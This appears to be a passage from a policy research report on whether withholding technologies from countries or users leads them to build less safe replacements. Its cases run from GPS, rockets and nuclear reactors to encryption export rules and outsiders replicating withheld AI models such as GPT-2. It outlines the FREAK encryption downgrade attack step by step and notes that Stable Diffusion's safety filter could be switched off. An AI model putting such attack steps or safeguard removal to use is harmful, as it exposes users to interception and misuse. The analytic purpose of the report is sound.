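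A company that loses access to a frontier model is in much the same position as an importer under the China Rule, because it used the product but did not make it. Most of the importers' additional patents had little to do with replacing the controlled goods. A bank or software firm that loses its API account is similarly unlikely to start training models, though it might rewrite its software to work with a weaker one. The Chinese suppliers, whose related patenting rose sharply, are a better comparison for independent development. Researchers studying responses to AI restrictions should therefore examine the domestic developers that excluded customers turn to, as well as the customers themselves.

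Two differences suggest that the response in AI would be smaller. The importers could replace only part of their American supply from other countries, whereas many users of a restricted model can switch to other providers or open-weight models. A supplier can also file patents one at a time at modest cost, but a frontier model can't be developed that way. Many small improvements could therefore add up to a large rise in patenting without producing one competitive system. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation led to lasting gains in productivity or technology.

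The World Bank results are more relevant to a laboratory that builds models. A laboratory that loses its API account keeps its ties with foreign researchers, so in that respect the loss is like losing a good. But if the laboratory used the foreign model as a research tool, the loss is closer to losing a collaborator. These results suggest that a laboratory with strong researchers of its own would be hurt less than one that had depended on foreign help.

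The results may also not apply to other countries. Almost all the modern evidence concerns China, which has a large home market, many capable engineers and a government willing to subsidise sanctioned firms. A smaller country could be just as motivated to build its own technology but produce much less. The studies cover restrictions that lasted years, so they are a poor guide to the effects of short delays.

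None of these studies measures safety, so an increase in innovation supports at most the first two links of the critics' claim. Cao and colleagues come closest to testing the third link, with their finding that sanctioned firms with American collaborators worked with Americans less afterwards. If developers learn safety practices from the same colleagues who share technical knowledge with them, losing those ties could weaken both their safety practices and their technical knowledge. But the study tracked inventors and patents, so its data cannot show whether any safety practices were lost.

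## Whether past technology denial led the excluded to build their own

Patent data can show whether firms did more research after losing access to a technology, but not whether a country built a complete system of its own. Governments have withheld at least three technologies large enough to compare with a frontier model: satellite navigation, long-range rockets and nuclear weapons. Some excluded countries built their own versions, others gave up, and many never started. Those that succeeded had usually wanted to build their own before they were denied access.

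### Satellite navigation

The US Defense Department conceived GPS in the 1970s as a military system and declared it fully operational in 1995. Anyone could use the civilian signal for free, but until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded its accuracy to roughly 100 metres. European governments had no say over the signal and no guarantee of keeping access to it. *Inside Galileo*, an account by Hein, an engineer who represented Germany in the project's early study groups, traces European interest in an independent system to concept studies in the 1980s.

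In 1998 the European Commission asked the United States to share control of GPS. The Commission's *Galileo* (1999) reports that American officials ruled out joint ownership, mainly for military reasons. If Europe adopted GPS as its standard, the United States would consider stating an intention to keep the signal free, stop degrading it and give notice before any planned withdrawal. The Commission still feared that a monopoly supplier could later impose charges, and that Europe would then find it "perhaps impossible to develop alternatives quickly". It proposed a European system, Galileo, at a cost of €2.2 billion to €2.9 billion. EU transport ministers approved the project in March 2002, almost two years after the United States had stopped degrading the GPS signal.

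Japan faced the same risk but did not build a global rival to GPS. The Commission noted that Japan had issued a joint statement with the United States recognising GPS as a global standard. Japan later launched a regional system that supplements GPS. The possibility of denial was therefore not enough by itself to make a rich ally build a full replacement.

Europe built Galileo for commercial and technological reasons as well as for independence. The European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo* gives independence as the chief reason, and SpaceNews reported that fear of an American shut-off had driven the project politically since the mid-1990s. But the European Commission also expected a global market worth €40 billion by 2005 and wanted European industry to have a share. Hein considers many of the official justifications exaggerated and only two sound: ending the GPS monopoly and joining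 the leaders in high technology. In the build-or-buy example, benefits of the second kind make building worthwhile at a lower chance of a cut-off. An American colleague also told Hein that GPS had stagnated but improved once Europe decided to compete, so even users who did not need Galileo may have gained from it.

Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, was slow and expensive to build. It began operations in 2016, eight years behind the original plan, according to Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Says Galileo Should Try Harder*. ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget* gives an auditors' figure of $11 billion for the cost, while Spatial Source's *Galileo over budget 13 years behind schedule* gives $14.2 billion, against an original budget of about $5 billion. Europe never lost access to GPS during the 17 years between the Commission's proposal and the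 start of operations.

China's system, BeiDou, also grew out of an earlier ambition. The engineer Chen Fangyun proposed satellite positioning for China in 1983, and the government started the programme in 1994, two years before the Taiwan Strait crisis to which popular accounts often trace it. The crisis may have made BeiDou more urgent, because Chinese officers suspected that the United States had interfered with the GPS signals their missiles used. China also tried working with a foreign partner. It signed a cooperation agreement on Galileo in 2003 and contributed money, then became less involved as BeiDou matured. BeiDou achieved global coverage in 2020, 26 years after the programme began, at a cost that press reports put at about $10 billion.

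### Rockets

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a denial regime, a standing arrangement by which suppliers withhold a technology from chosen recipients. The G7 countries formed it in 1987 as an informal understanding rather than a treaty. Members apply the strictest limits to rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Under its guidelines, the regime should not impede national space programmes, as long as these could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Such programmes are hard to identify because satellite launchers and ballistic missiles use nearly the same technology.

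India's space agency, ISRO, wanted a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and can put heavier satellites into high orbits. Its engineers had studied such engines since the early 1980s. In 1991 ISRO agreed to buy engines, and the technology to make them, from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos. The United States objected that the deal broke the MTCR guidelines and in 1992 imposed two years of sanctions on both agencies. Indian officials replied that cryogenic engines are poorly suited to missiles because the very cold fuel boils off, so a missile cannot be kept fueled and ready to launch. In 1993 Russia cancelled the technology transfer under American pressure but sold India seven finished rocket stages.

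India started its own engine project in 1994 with a budget of about 3.4 billion rupees, then just over $100 million. The engine failed on its first flight in 2010 and succeeded on its second in January 2014, so the project took about 20 years to produce a working engine, even though the design closely followed the Russian one. India already wanted to make the engine, and the 1991 contract would have let it do so with Russian help. Denial forced India to develop the engine independently and probably delayed it by years. India joined the MTCR in 2016, so an excluded country that builds its own technology may still eventually accept the suppliers' rules.

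The Condor II missile project had the opposite outcome. Argentina already had a missile programme when Egypt and Iraq joined it in the 1980s to develop a weapon with a range of about 1,000 kilometres. European companies supplied much of the technology. After 1987, MTCR members pressured those suppliers. Egypt and Iraq withdrew, and Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, who wanted better relations with the United States, cancelled the project in the early 1990s, before it had produced a working missile. Argentina joined the MTCR in 1993.

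The loss of suppliers badly hurt Condor II because the partners could not easily make the missing parts. Menem's foreign policy also mattered, so the MTCR was only partly responsible for the program's end. Two Middle Eastern countries got missiles without developing them from scratch. Iraq extended the range of Scud missiles it had bought from the Soviet Union, much as an excluded actor might adapt an open-weight model. In 1988, Saudi Arabia bought finished missiles from China, which had not yet agreed to follow the MTCR's rules.

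### Slowing down a superpower

The Soviet Union had far more engineers and money than the Condor partners. From 1949 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) coordinated Western limits on sales to the Soviet bloc. The limits covered arms, nuclear equipment and products with both civilian and military uses, such as computers.

Enforcement was weak. CoCom had only 14 staff in the 1980s and could not punish violators itself. Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled machines for milling propellers. US officials believed these machines made Soviet submarines much harder to detect. Soviet agencies also bought some goods through front companies and stole others. The CIA estimated in 1982 that about 70% of the militarily useful Western technology the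 Soviet Union acquired came through its intelligence services.

Stealing technology worked less well than buying it, however. Soviet users of smuggled equipment couldn't ask the manufacturer for help and often had unreliable manuals. Dependence on foreign designs also displaced original work. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base its main line of computers on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, rather than continue with a Soviet design. IBM had already introduced the System/360's successor by the time the first compatible Soviet-bloc machines appeared in the early 1970s.

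The Soviet case is the best support for the view that denial slows an adversary without stopping it, but CoCom's export controls were not the only cause of the Soviet lag. Central planning gave Soviet factories little reason to innovate, and many historians consider this the bigger problem. CoCom may therefore account for much less than the whole lag.

A frontier model would be easier to copy than a computer if its weights were stolen, because the thief could run as many copies as the available chips allowed. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that CoCom restricted machines and blueprints, while the June 2026 order restricted access to a running service. A service is harder to copy because an excluded actor has no machine to take apart, although the service's past answers could still be useful for distillation.

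### The dispute over nuclear controls

Scholars disagree about whether controls on supply still do much to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The dispute centres on the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates out the form of uranium a bomb needs. The United States tried early on to keep it from other countries. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy centrifuges from a West German firm, but US occupation authorities refused to allow the sale, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. Brazil later developed its own centrifuges and announced in 1987 that it had enriched uranium, though it did not build a bomb.

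Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state can now make a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled materials. His evidence includes the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and formerly secret British and American studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Union Carbide, a US government contractor, also judged in a now-declassified report that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small plant. But according to the National Security Archive, which published the report, Union Carbide concluded that such a country would need foreign help to do it quickly.

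Kemp thinks technical progress removed the barrier. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes him comparing the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which employed some 12,000 people, with a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria. The smaller plant could produce enough uranium for one bomb a year and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

Yet few countries have nuclear weapons. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says most countries with centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, did not go on to build a bomb, probably because they valued their economic and security ties with countries that opposed their doing so. He also says Libya, and possibly Iraq, struggled because their institutions could not run a research programme well. Technology controls can make that weakness worse, so even on his account the controls have some effect on a few countries.

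*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) studies a different tool, the threat to cut off trade, aid or military support if a country starts a weapons programme. The US Congress made that threat credible with new laws in the 1970s. Using data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan, Miller concludes that the threat deterred states that depended heavily on the United States. The governments that went ahead with weapons programmes after the laws passed were mostly isolated ones, which had the least to lose from a cutoff.

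Kemp and Miller could both be right. Kemp doubts that suppliers can keep the technology from a determined state, while Miller finds that a penalty can make a dependent state less determined. Miller's finding gives limited support to AI access restrictions as they currently work, because the countries that sanctions deterred kept their trade and protection by not building a bomb. A country that has already lost access to frontier models has no such reason to hold back, unless the supplier offers to restore access on certain terms.

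### Programmes that never began

Miller's argument rests on a selection problem that affects all these cases. Reviewing Miller's later book in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes that US sanctions stopped only three of 22 nuclear programmes that had already begun. He compares judging sanctions by that record to judging speeding laws by the drivers who are fined. A fair test would also count the drivers who slowed down to avoid a fine.

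Suppose that 20 governments are considering a weapons programme under threat of sanctions. Fifteen decide not to start. The other five start, and sanctions later stop one. A historian who looks only at programmes that began will find that sanctions worked in one case out of five, although 16 of the 20 governments have no weapon. But some of those 16 might have gone without one anyway. If ten of the 15 would have dropped the idea because of its cost, the threat and the sanctions together stopped six governments.

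The reviewers also question whether Miller's evidence shows that American policy had such a large effect. Julia Macdonald points out that the main nuclear exporters formed a suppliers' group in the mid-1970s, around the time Congress acted, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Fuhrmann makes a similar point about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Jayita Sarkar doubts that American policy was consistent enough to have had that effect, since the United States overlooked Pakistan's programme when it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

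Successful attempts to build denied technology, such as Britain's atomic programme and India's engine, are famous, while a project that a ministry rejected at the planning stage may leave little record. Lists of countries that built what others refused to sell them therefore exaggerate how often denial leads to building. Researchers could correct for this by recording what every country that lost access did next, including those that did nothing.

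### What separates the cases, and where AI falls

| Case | Plans before the denial or threat | Foreign supply afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo | Concept studies in the 1980s | Free GPS signal throughout | Service in 2016, 17 years after the 1999 proposal |
| BeiDou | Proposal in 1983 | GPS, and a partnership in Galileo | Global service in 2020, 26 years after the start |
| Indian cryogenic engine | Research from the early 1980s | Seven finished Russian stages | Working engine in 2014, after 20 years |
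| Condor II | Argentine missile programme | Suppliers under pressure to stop | Abandoned in the early 1990s |
| Soviet computers | Established domestic designs | Smuggled and stolen equipment | Machines based on older IBM designs |

In all of these cases, including the failure, the excluded actors already intended to build the technology before they were denied it, so prior intent seems closer to a requirement for building than a guarantee of success. Many AI programmes also predate the restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski report that sovereign AI had become a budget item across most of the G20 by 2026, and the United Arab Emirates had been investing heavily since early 2024, well before the June cut-off. A new national model is therefore weak evidence that denial prompted its development.

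Technical experience probably explains more of the difference between India and the Condor partners. India had been launching satellites on its own rockets for 14 years when it started work on the engine. China has comparable experience in AI, but few other countries do.

Buying a finished product reduces the need to build one, as Chinese missiles did for Saudi Arabia, while outside parts and expertise make building possible, as those from European companies did for Condor II. Open-weight models are closer to finished products. Most sovereign AI projects rely on foreign suppliers for parts. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which about 70% of the projects have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The country that restricts access to a frontier model may therefore also be able to delay the development of a replacement.

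The initial cost of frontier AI is similar to that of satellite navigation. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, a typical size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion, close to Galileo's original budget. But matching the leading AI developers is much harder than building an alternative to GPS, because a developer has to keep training new models to stay at the frontier, while a navigation satellite can work for more than a decade.

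Matching an older model gets easier over time. The centrifuge Kemp describes became easy to build because its design stayed the same while countries' engineering improved. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance about every eight months, which would cut it to an eighth in two years. So even if an access restriction kept a country permanently behind the leaders, it could keep a particular dangerous ability from that country for only a few years.

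## How safe past programmes were when cut off from foreign knowledge

A country that cannot buy a technology may still build its own safely. The third link in the critics' argument holds only if exclusion itself lowers safety. It could do so if engineers don't hear about hazards that others have already found, if the government rushes to catch up, or if lost trade leaves less money for precautions.

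There is only weak historical evidence that cutting programmes off from foreign knowledge made them less safe. British scientists had heard the main warning about their reactors years before the country's worst nuclear accident, and a warning also seems to have reached India before its most serious reactor fire. American limits on encryption exports clearly reduced security, but they did so by weakening the products that foreigners could buy.

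### Britain's reactors after the McMahon Act

British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, and their government expected the partnership to continue. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, ended it by barring the release of nuclear information to other countries, including allies. In January 1947 Britain decided to make its own bomb. It had to build reactors to produce plutonium, but the Americans had let only one British scientist, James Chadwick, visit theirs.

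The large American reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, used water for cooling. British engineers planned to do the same until they considered that if the water stopped flowing, the nuclear reaction would speed up and the core could melt. Because of this risk, the Americans had put their reactors at least 50 miles from any town of more than 50,000 people, a rule that would have excluded all of England and Wales. Britain could have built in Canada but did not want the Canadian government to own the reactors. Its engineers then worked out that air could cool a small plutonium reactor at about 40% lower cost. They built two air-cooled reactors, called piles, at Windscale on the north-west coast of England. Nuclear Engineering International describes two tons of hot air passing through the graphite and up the chimneys every second. Air cooling removed the danger of losing water, but the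 air would feed any fire.

The graphite slowed down neutrons so the reaction could continue. Neutrons also knock carbon atoms in graphite out of position, which stores energy that can later escape as a sudden burst of heat. The physicist Eugene Wigner had discovered this effect in Chicago during the war. British scientists knew about it but had little experience with graphite in a working reactor.

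Some American advice still reached the British, because an arrangement made in January 1948 allowed limited exchanges on certain subjects, including health and safety. That year Walter Zinn, who directed an American reactor laboratory, told them in which direction graphite expands. They redid their calculations and found that the reactor they were already building would not work. The physicist Edward Teller warned them that a release of stored energy might set fuel alight, and William Marley, a British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, also warned of fire. The designers considered the risk of fire slight compared with the dangers of water cooling.

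### What caused the Windscale fire

Both reactors heated up unexpectedly in 1952 while shut down. Closing them would have delayed the British bomb programme by up to four years. The staff instead began to anneal the graphite, heating it so that displaced atoms would move back and release their stored energy gradually. Government scientists attended the first two or three anneals, then left the work to the operators. Each anneal went differently, and the energy became harder to release. Even so, managers let the reactors run twice as much between anneals. The operators had 66 temperature sensors for the graphite and 20 for the uranium, in a core with 3,440 fuel channels.

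The hydrogen bomb added to the pressure. Winston Churchill publicly committed Britain to building one in March 1955, and by 1957 the government feared that a test ban would take effect before the bomb was ready. Britain had no time to build a separate reactor to make tritium, a form of hydrogen used in such weapons, so Windscale had to make it from a lithium-magnesium alloy that burns easily. In December 1956 engineers switched to cartridges that held a thicker rod of the alloy and had no outer can. Managers dismissed staff concerns about these materials.

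On 7 October 1957 the operators began the ninth anneal of Pile 1. Most of the core seemed to be cooling too early, so they heated it again the next day. The sensors were placed for normal running and missed the hottest parts of the core. By 10 October fuel was burning, and the operators made the fire worse by increasing the airflow to cool the pile. About 11 tons of uranium were alight before they flooded the channels with water and shut off the air.

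A committee under Sir William Penney, who had led the British bomb project, interviewed 37 people for its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile on 10 October 1957*. It concluded that the main cause of the accident was the second heating, which the operators had applied too soon and too quickly, and strongly criticised the site's technical and organisational arrangements. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) suggests that excess heat in the graphite and human error during the firefighting were major contributors to the risk.

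Withheld knowledge explains less of the accident than domestic choices do. The designers knew that energy stored in the graphite might start a fire, and the managers knew from 1952 that it could escape without warning. Britain may still have lacked detailed American experience of annealing, such as how fast to heat the graphite and where to measure it. Settling this would require comparing what American operators knew by 1957 with what they had told the British. Exclusion also had an indirect effect, because Britain might not have run the piles so hard if it had had access to American plutonium or weapons. But the British government also wanted its own bomb for prestige, so it might have built reactors anyway.

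The chimney filters are better evidence that contact with foreign experts helps. John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's atomic research laboratory, learned on a visit to the American reactor at Oak Ridge that staff had found uranium particles nearby. He ordered filters for the Windscale chimneys after construction had started, so they had to go at the top, and colleagues mocked them as "Cockcroft's Follies". Both he and the Oak Ridge staff had misunderstood the problem, since the particles turned out to have come from a chemical plant and not the reactor, but the filters caught much of the radioactive dust from the 1957 fire.

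### How hope of renewed cooperation encouraged secrecy

When the fire broke out, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan was trying to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States. President Eisenhower agreed on 25 October 1957 to ask Congress to change the McMahon Act. Penney submitted his report the next day. Daxue Sun quotes Macmillan's worry that publishing it might "put in jeopardy our chance of getting Congress to agree". Macmillan recalled the copies. On 8 November, according to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, he told MPs he was anxious to give them "the fullest possible information", but the government paper he presented gave only a less technical version of the findings. Penney's full report stayed secret until 1988. The government paper blamed some of the Windscale staff. A later history by Lorna Arnold, who had unrestricted access to the official files, contradicts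 this, according to Times Higher Education's *No stranger to fall-out*.

The clearest effect of exclusion on British safety practice was that the prospect of regaining American help gave the government a reason to hide an accident that other reactor operators could have learned from.

Congress changed the law, and the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958. The agreement let them exchange weapon designs and let Britain buy an American submarine reactor. Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test in November 1957 had made it a more useful partner, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik the month before had made the Americans keener to cooperate.

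The agreement probably made British weapons safer. Violet Club, which in 1958 became the first high-yield bomb in British service, contained so much uranium that a fire or a crash might have caused a nuclear explosion. To prevent this, ground crews kept its hollow core filled with thousands of steel balls, which they had to drain out before a flight. In the early 1960s Britain replaced the warhead with one based on an American design. However, Violet Club was a stopgap rushed into service, so its faults may owe as much to haste as to missing knowledge.

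### India's isolated reactors

After India's nuclear test in 1974, Canada stopped helping with the heavy-water power reactors it had designed for India, and other suppliers tightened their terms. Indian engineers finished a second Canadian-designed reactor in Rajasthan themselves. They then adapted the design for new plants, including two reactors at Narora in northern India.

On 31 March 1993, two blades broke off a turbine at India's Narora nuclear plant. The turbine shook so violently that it damaged nearby pipes, according to Himal Southasian's *A rotten core*. Escaping hydrogen caught fire, leaking oil fed the flames, and the whole plant lost electrical power. Smoke filled the control room. The operators shut down the reactor and fed water into the steam generators so that natural circulation could carry heat away from the core. An event report published by Laka, a Dutch nuclear archive,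 records no radioactive release but rates the accident level 3 on the seven-level international scale because the operators had lost many of their instruments. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reports that staff took two hours to control the fire and three more to put it out, which India's nuclear regulator called a "severe safety lapse".

If the physicist M. V. Ramana, a longstanding critic of the Indian programme, is right, India had the knowledge that would have prevented the Narora accident or made it much less serious. Anumukti (1993), an Indian anti-nuclear journal, complained that faulty turbines from the state-owned manufacturer BHEL were repeatedly shutting reactors down. A critic of technology denial might blame isolation for the turbine at Narora, but Ramana has written that a foreign company warned BHEL in 1989 about cracks in similar turbines and recommended a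 new blade design. BHEL prepared drawings, and the plant's operator did nothing with them until after the fire. Ramana also points out that the cables for Narora's backup power ran together through one duct without fire-resistant material. Engineers everywhere had known to separate such cables since a widely publicised fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975.

The wider safety record does not show whether being cut off from foreign knowledge made Indian reactors less safe. Outlook India lists other Indian accidents, including a heavy-water leak in 1988, a fire among the pumps of a Rajasthan reactor in 1992 and the collapse of a reactor dome under construction in 1994. Canadian reactors had accidents too, such as a burst pressure tube at Pickering in 1983. A fair test would compare accidents per year of operation at Indian and Canadian reactors of similar design, and allow for differences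 in age, spending and regulation.

India was also never completely isolated. Nuclear plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after Chernobyl, to share experience and review one another's plants, and India's state operator, NPCIL, took part despite the restrictions on supply. Indian engineers also attended international safety meetings. The proceedings of a fire-safety symposium published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, include a paper on WANO's fire reviews and one by N. K. Agarwal on upgrading Indian plants. The Clean Hydrogen Partnership, a European research body, cites Agarwal's paper in its account of what appears to be the Narora fire. The account lists improvements to fire protection and control-room conditions, among other changes, at both of the plant's units.

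It is harder to tell how much WANO itself helped. NPCIL (2017) describes constant contact with WANO after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, when WANO quickly sent operators a checklist. By then, though, the main suppliers had agreed to resume civil nuclear trade with India, so the episode is weak evidence about the years of isolation. WANO's reviews from the 1990s would be better evidence, but it keeps them confidential.

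Exclusion could also reduce safety by costing companies money. McLean and Whang's *Do sanctions spell disaster?* (2020) argues that economic sanctions lower the risk of industrial accidents by reducing factory output, but raise it by leading factories to cut spending on safety. The study found that sanctions increased accident damage only in non-democracies, and suggests that elected governments have more reason to enforce safety rules because voters can remove them from office. This supports the critics' third link for some excluded countries. Democracy may offer less protection in secret programmes, since voters cannot punish a government for an accident it has hidden.

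### Weakened encryption for export

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. American companies could generally sell encryption software abroad only if they weakened it, so web browsers came in a domestic version with 128-bit keys and an export version with 40-bit keys.

A key is a secret number, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities an attacker has to try. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tests a million keys a second can try them all in less than 13 days. With a 128-bit key, the same search would take 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as long. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about eight days, using roughly 120 workstations.

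Foreign developers filled some of the gap left by US export rules. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 about 18 months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption. Many of these products would probably have appeared without the export rules, because the internet was growing quickly. Two programmers in Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, wrote a free encryption library called SSLeay. It developed into OpenSSL, which later protected a large share of the world's websites. These products count against the third link in the critics' argument, because foreign developers offered stronger encryption than American companies could legally export.

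The United States lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, but many servers continued to accept the old export-grade encryption so that they could serve old browsers. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that took advantage of this:

1. A user's browser asks a website for a strongly encrypted connection.
2. An attacker on the network changes the message so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
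3. The server sends a 512-bit public key, and because of a bug the browser accepts it.
4. The attacker factors the key, which means finding the two prime numbers that the server multiplied to make it, and can then read or alter the traffic.

The last step took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. More than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, as was the website of the National Security Agency, the US codebreaking agency.

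The Logjam attack, announced two months later, used a weakness in the connection protocol itself, so it worked even against browsers without the FREAK bug. It targeted Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret over an open line. Most of the computation needed to break it depends only on a large prime number that many servers share. About 8% of the million most popular websites still accepted the export-grade version of Diffie-Hellman, and 82% of those used the same 512-bit prime. After about a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

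Both attacks threatened Americans as well as foreigners, 15 years after the restrictions had largely ended. The researchers showed that people were exposed but did not show that criminals had used the flaws. Still, the cause is much clearer than at Windscale or Narora, since nobody would have built export-grade encryption into these products without the export rules. The case shows that a restriction can raise total risk even if no excluded actor builds anything dangerous. It applies to AI mainly where a supplier weakens users' protection, for example by withholding a model's ability to find flaws in their own software. A safeguard that stops a model from helping with an attack does not weaken users' protection in that way.

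### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

Rivals have sometimes shared safety ideas while keeping weapon designs secret. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, for both US and allied forces (The White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). That December John McNaughton, a senior Defense Department lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly because American officials wanted the Soviet Union to adopt similar ones. Soviet weapons later had locks, though it is unclear how much the American example influenced this.

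The United States was more cautious about sharing the technology itself. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly helped France with such locks from the early 1970s but had turned down a Chinese request in the 1990s. After the September 11 attacks, it gave Pakistan equipment and training to protect its weapons but withheld the locks. American lawyers thought sharing them would break the law, and Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. An AI developer might be just as suspicious of safety software from a government that had cut off its access to frontier models.

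### Whether safety knowledge can be shared separately

These cases suggest that some safety knowledge is easy to share without helping the recipient build the technology. Someone who learns that code locks exist learns almost nothing about how to make a bomb, but the details of a lock built deep inside a warhead may reveal a good deal about the warhead. Zinn's information about graphite could not be separated in this way, because the same facts exposed a hazard and allowed Britain to build a working reactor. In encryption, the protection and the restricted technology were largely the same thing, since the American government wanted to deny foreign users the long keys that protected them.

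Safety information is easiest to share when the recipient already has the technology. A WANO warning about turbine fires gives little new capability to a company that already runs reactors, and Teller's warning would have been useless to a country without reactors. AI developers could exchange accounts of accidents and failed safeguards without handing over weights or training methods. Some material would still need protection, since a detailed account of how users got round a safeguard also shows others how to do it. A test for dangerous biological knowledge may also contain the answers, so developers may be able to share the results more freely than the test itself.

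## What outsiders did when AI companies withheld models or blocked regions

AI companies began withholding models in 2019, and outsiders' responses test the critics' claim more directly than the reactor and rocket cases do. Several groups trained their own versions of the early closed models, when this cost far less than it does now. Users who lost access through later regional blocks mostly seem to have switched to other models or bypassed the blocks.

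### The students who copied GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a prompt with fairly convincing text. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It released a version with 124 million parameters straight away, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August.

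By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet published a model of the full size. Some outsiders also copied OpenAI's caution. Hugging Face, which develops and hosts AI models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington both adopted staged release. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator, pointing out that models of that size were already public. These examples count against the third link in the critics' argument, because the outsiders adopted a new safety norm that nobody could force on them.

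In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University published a full-size copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that they replicated the model because OpenAI had not released it and they wanted others to be able to build on it. The students had never worked on language models before. They adapted code from the Allen Institute team and rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided it free. They asked GPT-2's creators about details several times and got no answer.

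The students thought it was safe to publish because many other people could do the same and large language models were then the best tool for detecting machine-written text. Their copy was no easier to misuse than the original, since OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's only real safeguard was the delay, and the students ended it about two and a half months early. When OpenAI released the full model that November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" and acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate language models without a release.

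### Open versions of GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. It withheld the weights and offered the model through an API, reviewed customers' apps before they went live and could cut off anyone who broke its rules. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met online that July, set out to build an open equivalent. One of its founders, Connor Leahy, had copied GPT-2 as a student in 2019 but decided not to publish the result after talking to OpenAI. EleutherAI now argued that safety researchers outside the large companies needed weights they could study. Its largest model of the period, GPT-NeoX-20B, had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3.

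Two much larger projects matched GPT-3's size in 2022. Meta released OPT-175B, partly because researchers could not examine the weights of models that companies offered only through APIs. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer with a computing grant worth about €3 million. BigScience also objected to a few companies' control over large models, but open access to GPT-3 would not have met its other aim, which was a model that worked well in many languages. It trained BLOOM on 46 languages.

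Other developers built models about the size of GPT-3 for commercial or national reasons. Huawei announced a Chinese-language model with up to 200 billion parameters in April 2021, and AI21 Labs started selling API access to a 178-billion-parameter model that August. Most people who wanted to use GPT-3 did not try to build anything comparable. OpenAI said in March 2021 that tens of thousands of developers were using its API.

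The safety norms of the replicas varied widely. EleutherAI let anyone use its models for any purpose. Meta allowed only non-commercial research with OPT and required people to apply for the largest version, a policy that was in some ways stricter than OpenAI's. BigScience banned a list of harmful uses in its licence but could not see what people did with downloaded copies. All three were more open to outside evaluators than OpenAI, because researchers could inspect their models directly.

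### Stable Diffusion

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which creates images from written descriptions. OpenAI admitted users slowly from a waiting list. That August the British company Stability AI, working with academic researchers in Munich and the start-up Runway, released the weights of a rival model, Stable Diffusion.

The researchers published the underlying method in December 2021, before anyone outside OpenAI had heard of DALL-E 2, so the method was not a response to the restrictions on that model. Closure had more influence on the training data, which LAION, a German non-profit, assembled after OpenAI had declined to publish the image collections behind its earlier models. An open image generator would probably have appeared in 2022 or soon afterwards even if DALL-E 2 had launched without a waiting list.

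Stable Diffusion had clearly weaker safeguards than DALL-E 2. OpenAI had removed explicit sexual and violent images from DALL-E 2's training data, and it blocked many prompts. Stability AI's standard software included a filter for sexual images, but users could switch it off. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in October 2023 that offenders were using open image models to make child sexual abuse material. Of all the replicas, Stable Diffusion best supports the critics' view that outsiders' models can cause harm the original would have prevented, but it is much weaker evidence that restricting DALL-E 2 caused that harm.

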